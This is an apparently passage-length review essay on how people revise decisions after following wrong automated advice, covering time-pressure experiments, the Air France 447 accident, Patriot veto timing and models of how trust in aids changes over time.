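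The life-support task would suit a study of reversals. A repair took 60 seconds, and if it was the wrong one, the warning light stayed red until the student ordered the right one. That is almost conclusive evidence that the diagnosis was wrong, so a student's trust in the aid should hardly matter by then. But the researchers counted an error as soon as a student accepted the wrong diagnosis, and in the second experiment they ended the session there. The results therefore explain why people follow wrong advice despite checking it, but not how soon they would have noticed the failed repair.

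### Taking over when automation misses a problem

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly people notice that automation has failed to act. They had 204 students direct simulated air traffic and keep aircraft from getting too close together. For half the students, the automation found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to intervene. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

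The two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts, but students with the more powerful automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer on the ones they resolved. This is probably because the other students had been judging distances between aircraft all along, while those with the more powerful automation could let it do this for them. The other students also made more unnecessary interventions, so they may have been faster partly because they were more ready to act.

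The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust on ten-point scales every three minutes. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. When trust was higher than usual, the odds were higher by a factor of 1.36. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had linked rising trust to slower responses, but the new experiment did not replicate that result. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have reported more trust when they had learned to predict what the automation would do. This would fit the idea that rising trust can be well calibrated and need not make people careless.

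Nobody in this experiment acted on wrong advice, so the 12.1 seconds do not measure how long a reversal takes. People who have just acted on advice may notice a failure sooner because they are watching for the result, or later because they have committed to a diagnosis. The experiment does suggest that people who have left the judging to automation need extra time to start judging for themselves, which a pilot must also do to reverse an action.

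### Air France 447

In all these experiments, anyone who read the instruments correctly would have found the right answer, but feedback in real operations can be much worse. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, examined the crew's actions in detail in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

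Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls lost a protection that normally prevents a stall. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. To recover, the crew needed to lower the nose.

Automated advice contributed to the problem but did not start it. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back several times. Four seconds before the main stall warning began, the bars reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them, and that their return may have made them seem trustworthy. The crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included switching the flight director off. However,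 the pilot had been pulling the nose up before the bars called for a climb. BEA lists several possible reasons for this, including surprise, an earlier wish to climb and mental overload.

The stall warning then became misleading. It depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The sensors need enough airflow to measure this angle, so the computers reject the measurements when all three airspeed readings are below 60 knots, partly to prevent false alarms. As the stall deepened, the angle reached about 40 degrees, but the warning stopped because the airspeed readings had fallen below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

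Under the earlier rule, the warning now had a different meaning. Suppose a pilot lowers the nose, thinks this is equally likely to be right or wrong, and then hears the warning. If warnings are normally four times as likely after a wrong action, the pilot will conclude that there is an 80% chance that lowering the nose was wrong. But if the warning in this situation is four times as likely after the right action, the chance is actually 20%. Careful reasoning would not have helped a pilot who did not know about the 60-knot limit. According to BEA, the manuals did not describe how the warning worked.

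This reversal of the warning's meaning probably did not decide the outcome. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the main stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the reversal, and the crew never mentioned it. In earlier incidents of this kind, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. On Air France 447, a brief warning just after the autopilot disconnected may have made the later one less believable. An altitude alert had also been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main warning, so the crew may not have registered the new sound.

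The pilot may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. Buffeting, the shaking that comes with a stall, and the noise of the air can both seem like signs of excessive speed. The pilot said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the power and tried to extend the speedbrakes. At other moments the pilot applied full power, as if responding to a stall. The other co-pilot told the captain that they had "tried everything". This resembles the pattern De Keyser and Woods described, in which people try one response after another without considering the explanation that fits.

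The captain had been resting and came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had missed the events leading up to the stall, the aircraft was still near its cruising altitude, and the warning was stopping and starting. This could have made the problem hard to see even for someone who had not committed to a diagnosis. The investigators concluded that by then it was doubtless too late to regain control.

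The BEA suggests that showing pilots information such as the angle of attack would help them make sense of a stall warning. On Air France 447, the displayed angle would have fallen whenever the pilot lowered the nose, a sign that the action was working. However, the display would have had to keep working at speeds below 60 knots, or it would have gone blank just when the warning stopped.

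## What time pressure does to revision

The crew of Air France 447 had to make sense of contradictory signs while the aircraft was falling. Researchers can't easily recreate that in a laboratory, so most use time limits to create pressure. The effect on people's decisions depends on which part of the task the time limit shortens, which explains some of the apparent conflict between experimental results.

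### Four kinds of time pressure

An experimenter can limit how long people see the evidence, then let them take as long as they like to answer. The experimenter can also set a deadline for each answer, as in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), where people had either 15 or 4 seconds for each scenario. A limit on the whole task lets people decide which cases deserve more time. In real operations, the pressure may come from a situation that gets worse on its own, with no set deadline.

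| Kind of pressure | Example | Likely effect on revision |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to view the evidence | A photograph disappears after two seconds | First answers are worse, so good advice contradicts them more often |
| A deadline for answering | A controller must reply within four seconds | There is less time to weigh the advice against one's own view |
| A limit on the whole task | A pathologist has a tray of slides to finish by noon | Time spent checking one case is lost to the others |
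| A situation that worsens by itself | An iced aircraft loses height | Waiting reduces what a correction can still achieve |

In the race model of quick choices, a shorter look gives people less evidence, while a deadline pushes them to lower the threshold of evidence at which they choose. Both lead to more wrong first answers, but people who had only a short look may still have plenty of time to consider the advice, unlike those with a tight deadline.

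Kinds of time pressure can also overlap. A pilot flying in icing may see the wing for only a second, have to answer the controller at once, and be losing height the whole time.

### How long a reversal takes

When a situation worsens by itself, a reversal is useful only if

time left ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond.

The time it takes to notice a problem includes any wait for signs of failure to appear, so it depends partly on the aircraft or plant. Suppose a pilot has pulled the nose up on wrong advice, and in 15 seconds the aircraft will be too low to recover. The pilot needs 5 seconds to notice that the airspeed is falling, 3 to decide that the advice was wrong and 1 to move the controls, and the wing needs 4 to regain lift. That adds up to 13 seconds, which leaves 2 to spare. If the pilot spends 3 more seconds wondering whether the first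 action needs longer to work, the correction comes too late.

A wrong action can also shorten the time left. Suppose an aircraft will be too low in 20 seconds, and the wrong action doubles its sink rate. A pilot who immediately follows wrong advice then has only 10 seconds, too few for the 13-second sequence. A pilot who spends 6 seconds checking and catches the error has 14 seconds left and needs only 5 to act and let the wing respond. But if the advice had been right, the aircraft would have lost height needlessly during those 6 seconds of checking.

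Of the delays in the formula, a clearer display can shorten the time to notice and practice can shorten the time to decide, but neither makes the wing recover faster. If the system's own response takes longer than the time left, training cannot make a reversal work, and the only option is to improve the first choice.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the time people had to view the evidence. They asked 129 people online whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants answered in their own time, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again without another look at the faces. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

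The first-answer figures below are calculated from averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Trials on which people changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their decisions significantly more often after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10. But as Hua and colleagues point out, people who had a shorter look also made more mistakes at first, so an accurate system contradicted them more often and they had more occasions to switch. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that time pressure made people readier to give in to the system.

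A rough correction is to divide the changes by the share of wrong first answers. This gives similar figures for all three viewing times, at 48% for 2 seconds, 49% for 5 seconds and 46% for 10 seconds. Each figure could be off by a few points because the system was sometimes wrong too, so a wrong first answer did not always mean a disagreement. Even so, much of the extra switching seems to have come from worse first answers rather than a greater willingness to follow the system.

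Across the whole experiment, people switched to a right answer 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times. They still scored far below the 92.3% they would have scored by copying the system every time.

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under greater pressure, but did not find this. However, the system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level after a 2-second view, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. This is roughly the pattern they predicted, but it could be due to chance.

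The statistical test may also have understated any increase in harmful switches, because it compared the falls in percentage points. With a shorter view, people gave fewer right first answers on these pairs, so they had fewer to abandon. This confound therefore makes the effect of pressure on harmful switches look smaller, although it makes the effect on switching in general look larger.

People who said they were guessing switched to the system's answer on about 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who said they were definitely right switched on 6.7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. These percentages include trials on which the system agreed with them. Confidence was fairly similar across the three viewing times even though accuracy differed, so participants may not have allowed enough for how little they had seen.

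The result is also less secure than the significance tests suggest. Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern in an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. They suspect the participants were too accurate on their own to need much help.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Experts can respond to time pressure in a similar way. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a bar changed colour as time ran out, and the image and the AI's advice blurred after three-quarters of the time. The experts could still submit an estimate after the countdown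 ended, so the timer limited how long they saw the image clearly but didn't force them to answer in time.

The 2024 and 2026 papers describe the same number of experts, with the same spread of ages and experience, and the same images and timer. They are two analyses of one experiment and should be counted as one study. In the 2026 paper, the average weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The 2024 paper gives 0.49 and 0.55.

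This increase may have been reasonable. Without the AI, the experts' average error grew from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 when the countdown ran, and people whose own judgement gets worse should rely more on advice. If the two sources make independent errors and neither leans systematically high or low, the best weight is

weight on advice = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (AI's error)²].

If the AI's typical error is also 13.6 points, the best weight is 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, about the same rise as Rosbach and colleagues observed. The AI's real error may have been larger or smaller, but a heavier weight under pressure does not prove over-reliance.

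The rise in weight of advice under time pressure may not prove that the advice had more influence. An expert who looks at the same image again after two weeks will often give a different figure without any advice. The version of weight of advice that Rosbach and colleagues used counts movement in either direction, so it can rise because hurried estimates are less consistent. They also fitted a regression in which the AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the influence of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But an inconsistent first estimate is a worse predictor of the final one, so the regression has a milder form of the same problem. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much estimates change without advice.

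Rosbach and colleagues also counted harmful switches, treating a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a particular DNA test needs. They found 19 harmful switches in 280 cases with the countdown and the same number without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. The researchers interpret the larger errors under pressure as a more severe form of automation bias, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

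On this yes-or-no question, the AI did slightly more harm than good. The experts crossed the 25% line to agree with it 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. Yet their average error was smaller with the AI than without it. A hospital would need to know which of these two measures matters for treatment before judging whether the AI helped.

### Hurrying people who see the advice first

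In the face-matching and pathology experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with one that showed the advice from the start. Online participants used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create pressure, the researchers displayed one timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

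In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks that alternated between timers and no timers. Those who saw the advice first followed 51% of the poor recommendations without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant increase. However, participants tended to keep hurrying after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden a difference.

The second experiment removed that problem. Each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without them:

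| | Poor advice followed, no timers | Poor advice followed, timers | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |

In the second experiment, time pressure did significantly increase over-reliance among people who saw the advice first. The increase was smaller among those who answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. This experiment is the better test because nobody carried habits over from one condition to the other, so on balance the study supports the view that pressure increases over-reliance when advice comes first.

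Some of that rise may not be due to the advice. Half of the poor recommendations were for medicines that would work but were not the best. A hurried person who stops at the first medicine that works could pick the same one as the AI by coincidence. People who saw the advice first gave no independent answer, so there is no way to tell how often this happened.

Having people answer first also slows them down. Under time pressure, accuracy was 76% for those who answered first and 74% for those who saw the advice first. At the speeds they worked, those who saw the advice first would gain about 1.08 points a minute and lose about 0.38, while those who answered first would gain about 0.83 and lose about 0.26. Showing the advice first is therefore better unless losing a point matters a little more than twice as much as gaining one. In a clinic that ratio could be far higher, and it would differ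 from one decision to the next.

People who often followed poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In a further analysis of participants who saw a mixture of arrangements under time pressure, this group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. For the other participants, answering first took longer and made little difference to accuracy on hard puzzles. A designer could therefore require an initial answer only from the people who benefit, and only in the cases where it helps them, although this study did not test such a system.

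### Pressure before the advice and after it

When people answer once before seeing advice and again after, a time limit can apply to either answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two limits separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it.

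The second effect makes sense if keeping an answer takes less time than changing it. A person who has two seconds to respond to a contradiction may just confirm their first answer. The same amount of pressure could therefore increase or reduce switching, depending on whether it weakens the first answer or cuts short the reconsideration.

The order of advice and assessment also matters in luggage screening. In two experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020) limited the time people had to inspect X-ray images, with aids of high or low reliability. Time pressure led to worse decisions, and an aid reduced the damage only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

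Earlier work had suggested that time pressure could help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and were less accurate than it was. When hurried, they followed the aid more and matched or exceeded its accuracy.

These results are compatible if pressure sometimes stops people from rejecting good advice and sometimes makes their own judgement worse. But an operator who always copies the aid cannot be more accurate than it is. To do better, the operator has to reject some of its wrong advice, which requires checking that a short deadline makes harder. If staff do best when they have no time to think, they may be adding little to the aid.

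### A limit on the whole task

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance software developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with whatever AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and used a language model to estimate how many steps each job would have taken without AI. On average, AI saved an estimated 45% of the steps with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit.

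The developers with less time also reused the AI's output directly more often (in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% for the others) and rejected it less often (15.6%, compared with 22.8%). These categories describe how closely people engaged with the output, but not whether they were right to accept it. Someone who rejects less may be overlooking errors or may have stopped rejecting code that was good enough.

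The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that pressure increases reliance, citing the face-matching and alien experiments among others, and used the two time limits to check that their new measure could detect the increase. More conventional measures, such as the share of the final code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups. If the new measure had shown no difference either, the researchers might reasonably have concluded that the measure was at fault.

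### Ninety seconds to replan

Revision is harder when people have already built something on their first choice. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, created this situation in a military planning simulation. Participants, mostly university students, matched cruise missiles to missions by hand or by asking an aid for a plan. The aid's plans obeyed all the strict rules but were usually not the best possible, and participants knew this.

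Each participant had five minutes. In the high-pressure version, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' order of importance, leaving participants 90 seconds to change their plans. Among the 16 people in the analysis, the odds of calling on the aid more often were twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequences of actions used to build them changed significantly.

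The doubled odds are hard to attribute to time pressure because the new orders both made the old plan wrong and left little time to fix it. A planner with a whole hour might also have asked for a new plan. Separating the two effects would have required a condition in which the priorities changed but planners had plenty of time.

Several participants told the researchers afterwards that they should have used the aid after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some others had refused to use it at all because they expected to do better by hand, and the researchers thought the change hurt these people most. The participant with the best result under pressure trusted the aid to be good enough. He asked it for a new plan and then improved the plan by changing a pair of missiles.

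Time pressure can therefore leave people stuck with their current method even when they could switch to a quicker one with a click. Practice with changed orders might help, since the participants had never had to replan before. The simulation, though, tested how people revise a plan after their goals change. They had to undo only their own work, and they could still rearrange all of it because no missile had been launched.

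### When a check is worth the delay

Following advice without checking it can be the right decision when time is short. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, following wrong advice causes a loss of 100, and a check would catch 80% of the errors. Without the check, the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With the check, 2% of the advice is still wrong and undetected, so the average loss from errors is 2. The check therefore prevents an average loss of 8, and is worth making only if the delay causes a smaller loss than that.

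In general, a check pays when

chance that the advice is wrong × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the delay.

This assumes that a check never leads anyone to reject good advice. If it does so 5% of the time, and each of those mistakes also causes a loss of 100, it adds an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The benefit of checking falls from 8 to 3.5, so a delay that causes a loss of 5 is no longer worthwhile. Hurried checks may well cause more of these false rejections.

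An operator can also make a shorter check. Suppose a full check takes time worth 5 and saves 8, while a glance at one instrument takes time worth 2, catches half of all errors and saves 5. Either option leaves the operator 3 better off. If each second becomes worth twice as much, the full check loses 2 overall, but the glance still gains 1. Greater time pressure is therefore often a reason to look at only the most informative instrument, and it justifies skipping the check entirely only when it is extreme.

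If the action is reversible, there is a third possibility, which is to act immediately and check while the action takes effect. Suppose a mistake that the operator catches at this stage costs 30, because of the height already lost, and that the check still catches 80% of errors. The average loss is then

0.1 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) = 4.4.

This is better than checking first, which gives a total loss of 7, including 5 from the delay. But people who have already acted may be less alert to signs that they were wrong. If they catch only 40% of the errors, the average loss rises to 7.2 and the advantage disappears. Acting first is also a bad idea if a reversal saves little. If each mistake caught late led to a loss of 90, the average loss would be 9.2 even with the better rate of detection.

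### Systems that act unless someone stops them

In the cases so far, advice took effect only if the operator acted. Some automated systems instead act on their own unless an operator vetoes the action in time. Engineers call this "management by exception". Under "management by consent", the system waits for approval.

The difference matters most when time runs out before the operator has finished checking. The operator has then in effect rejected the advice under management by consent, but accepted it under management by exception. An observer who counted only outcomes would find under-reliance in the first case and over-reliance in the second, though the operator's trust and behaviour were the same in both.

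Whether a system should act or wait by default when the operator runs out of time depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the system is right 90% of the time, acting by default produces a wrong action in one of every ten such cases, and waiting produces a missed action in the other nine. Acting is therefore better on average if a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one. A system that shuts down an overheating pump easily meets this condition, but one that launches weapons may not.

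Mary Cummings, an engineer who also worked on the strike-planning experiment, has used the American Patriot air-defence system to illustrate the danger. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator intervenes. Cummings wrote that operators had about 15 seconds to veto an attack, which she considered too short to sort out false radar tracks or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

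The value of a veto depends on how many checks the operator can complete before time runs out. If confirming an aircraft's identity by radio takes 30 seconds, an operator with 15 seconds to veto must decide without that confirmation. Adding a second operator or a larger button would not help, because the check would still take 30 seconds.

The loss of the Tornado does not fit this account perfectly. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and received no reply to its electronic request for identification. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched in what they believed was self-defence. This was closer to acting on wrong advice than to missing a veto. Their training had concentrated more on recognising threats in general than on false alarms.

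The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have served as a check that required no action. But the crew had to weigh that possible benefit against the risk that the missile was real and waiting could kill them.

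## How trust changes after advice proves wrong

A reversal happens within one episode, but trust changes across episodes because operators remember earlier ones. Trust affects later reversals because it determines how likely the operator initially thinks a message is to be right. If an earlier false message has lowered a pilot's trust, a sign that the new message is wrong may be enough to justify reversing, even if the pilot would once have dismissed it.

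Reversals also affect what the pilot learns about the aid. A pilot who reverses and feels the aircraft recover has good evidence that the advice was wrong. A pilot who abandons a correct recovery too soon, then survives by flying out of the cloud, may wrongly remember the advice as bad. A pilot who overrides a report of tail ice and lands safely may never find out whether there was ice. Many laboratory tasks avoid this problem by telling people the right answer after every trial.

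### Why the same error can cost more or less trust

A computer system might wrongly tell two patients that they are at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, which finds the growths in time. The other can't afford an examination and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but people may judge it more harshly in the second. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly.

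*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) uses this example to introduce an experiment with 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then tried to recognise which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen. For each pair, they gave a first answer, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew only that it was imperfect.

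| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the aid contradicted a right answer, people lost 5.0 points of trust if they gave in and 3.7 if they kept their answer, which is an outcome bias. The bias was not significant after correct advice (1.9 against 1.6). However, participants chose whether to give in, and they probably did so more often when their trust was high. High trust has further to fall, which could explain part of the difference in losses.

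Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which a person's trust in the advice depends on how it compares with their own first answer. Correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong (1.9) than when the person had also been right (1.2). Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person had been right (5.0) than when the person had also been wrong (4.2), but this difference was only marginally significant.

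The contrast effect may be more reasonable than outcome bias. If an aid fails on a picture that someone recognised easily, it may fail on easy cases in general. If it succeeds where the person failed, it can help with cases the person gets wrong. But operators learn nothing more about the aid's accuracy from whether a mistake led to a bad final answer.

If outcome bias also applies to reversals, a pilot who corrects the aid's mistake in time will lose less trust in it than one who stalls, and the near miss will do less to make that pilot careful next time. This is an extrapolation, because the participants who avoided a bad outcome had kept their own answer and had no action to undo.

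### A model of trust over several episodes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust with two running tallies, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting tallies represent what the person believed before using the aid, and all four numbers can differ from person to person. Suppose that someone starts with tallies of 7 and 3, that a success adds 1 and that a failure adds 2:

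| Event | α | β | Trust | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | |
| Success | 8 | 3 | 72.7% | +2.7 |
| Success | 9 | 3 | 75.0% | +2.3 |
| Failure | 9 | 5 | 64.3% | −10.7 |
| Success | 10 | 5 | 66.7% | +2.4 |
| Success | 11 | 5 | 68.8% | +2.1 |
| Failure | 11 | 7 | 61.1% | −7.6 |

After the first failure, it would take six successes in a row to bring trust back to 75%. The second failure lowers trust less than the first because the person has more experience to weigh against it.

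A failure can move trust further than a success even if the person gives both the same weight. With a success tally (α) of 9 and a failure tally (β) of 3, adding 1 for a failure lowers trust by 5.8 points, while adding 1 for a success raises it by only 1.9. With equal weights, the drop is always α/β times the rise, so anyone whose trust is above 50% will react more strongly to failures. Good calibration requires this asymmetry. An aid that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times for every failure, so trust can stay level only if one failure lowers it as much as four successes raise it.

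In the picture experiment, the three losses in the table have a simple average of 4.3 points and the three gains 1.6, a ratio of about 2.7. Giving successes and failures equal weight would produce that ratio at a trust level of 73%, and the three groups ended the experiment at 57, 74 and 82 out of 100. Losses could therefore be larger than gains without people being especially sensitive to failure. The match is only rough, because a trust rating is not exactly a probability.

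Guo and Yang did find extra sensitivity to failure in other data. They fitted the model to 39 people who steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats, and failures carried more weight than successes for most of them. Unequal weights have a lasting effect. If an aid is right with probability r, trust in the model eventually settles at

r × success weight / [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight].

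If a person's trust in an aid equals the weighted share of its advice that was right, an aid that is right 80% of the time is trusted at 80% when correct and incorrect advice count equally, but at 67% when failures count double. Longer use does not change either figure.

The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. Using each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that helped its accuracy. The model did not fit some people well, including some whose trust swung widely throughout and four who almost always reported very little trust.

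The tallies also weight old and new successes equally, which is a poor assumption if the aid's reliability can change. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several learning models using data from 240 students who classified ships with an aid. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one. In every condition, a model that assumed fixed reliability and weighted all past experience equally best described at most 9% of the students who could be clearly classified. The most recent result had too much influence on the students' estimates.

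The model that did best overall has two estimates, a slow one and a fast one. After each result, both move part of the way towards 100% for a success or 0% for a failure. The person reports the slow estimate unless the gap between the two becomes large, which suggests that the aid has changed, and then reports the fast one. Suppose both start at 75%, the slow one moves 3% of the way and the fast one 35%, and the person switches at a gap of 30 points. These values are close to the averages that Strickland and colleagues estimated. One failure lowers the reported figure only to 73%. A second failure in a row drops it to 32%, and one success brings it back to 71%. For such an operator, two failures close together would lower the reported figure far more than two a month apart.

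### When the aid confirms a mistake

An aid can also be wrong by confirming a person's error, as when a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong medicine and a scanner identifies it as the right one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied such false reassurance with 35 students, who completed 60 trials each. In each trial, the student had 15 seconds to choose which of five pictures showed a given shape from another angle. The aid then named the shape in the chosen picture, and the student had 10 seconds to press "I was right" or "I was wrong".

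After a student chose wrongly, the aid could err by naming the shape the student was looking for, which seemed to confirm the choice, or by naming some other shape that was not in the picture.

| After a wrong first choice | Aid named some other shape | Aid confirmed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students who correctly pressed "I was wrong" | 63% | 24% |
| Time taken to decide | 4.8 s | 3.3 s |
| Average change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |

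Kim and colleagues interpret the larger loss of trust after false confirmation as outcome bias, since that error usually led to a worse result. But students had good reason to forgive the other error whatever the result. Although an aid that named a different wrong shape had misread the picture, its answer still correctly implied that the student had chosen wrongly.

False confirmation is dangerous because it gives a person no reason to look again, whereas a disagreement with the aid means at least one of them must be wrong. The aid's approval is also evidence for the answer. In this task, the aid approved about 80% of right choices and 10% of wrong ones, so a student who was 50% sure before the aid's approval should have been 89% sure afterwards. Most of the students who accepted a false confirmation may therefore have decided sensibly, even though their answer was wrong.

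In the picture-recognition experiment, people almost never abandoned an answer that the aid had confirmed. Only one of the 75 participants ever did so when the answer was wrong, and five did when it was right.

An aid that agrees with a wrong diagnosis can also delay its reversal. Suppose that each bad sign is four times as likely if a pilot's diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. One sign is enough for a pilot who was 50% sure of the diagnosis to conclude that it is probably wrong. A pilot who was 89% sure, because an aid had agreed, needs two independent signs to reach the same conclusion, and loses height while waiting for the second.

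### Aids that improve or get worse

Trust in an aid can fall even as the aid becomes more reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge, over 300 trials, which of two colours dominated an image. One group's aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability, and the other's declined from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, with an aid that improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose.

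Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and recommend that people start using an aid only once it is reliable enough. But their participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right. The two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, so people could hardly check the aid by eye, and some may not have noticed that it was improving.

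Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the 50% and 100% conditions with 80 people who answered both before and after seeing the advice. This time, trust stayed roughly level in both groups. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and to decrease as it got worse. These trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant by itself.

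Holland and colleagues take this as a sign that people's use of an aid can change independently of their trust. Use can change even when people have learned nothing about the aid. Suppose someone's first answers are right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, this person gives up 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, because the wrong answers feel less certain. With a perfect aid, every disagreement involves a wrong first answer, so the person switches in 40% of disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, only 30% of disagreements involve a wrong first answer, so the switch fraction falls to 26% even though the person's habits are the same.

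Missing feedback does not fully explain why trust can fail to follow an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the right answer after every trial. One group started with a perfect aid that fell to chance accuracy by the end, while the other started with an aid that was right 50% of the time and became perfect. Trust did not measurably change in either group as reliability changed, and the group that started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout.

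The students who classified ships did adjust their estimates of the aid's accuracy, but slowly. They gave an estimate after every ship, while the people judging colours rated a general statement about trust every ten trials. Giving a number each time may help people keep better track of the aid's accuracy. Even so, *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* reports that a period of low reliability in a ship-classification task lowered people's later estimates.

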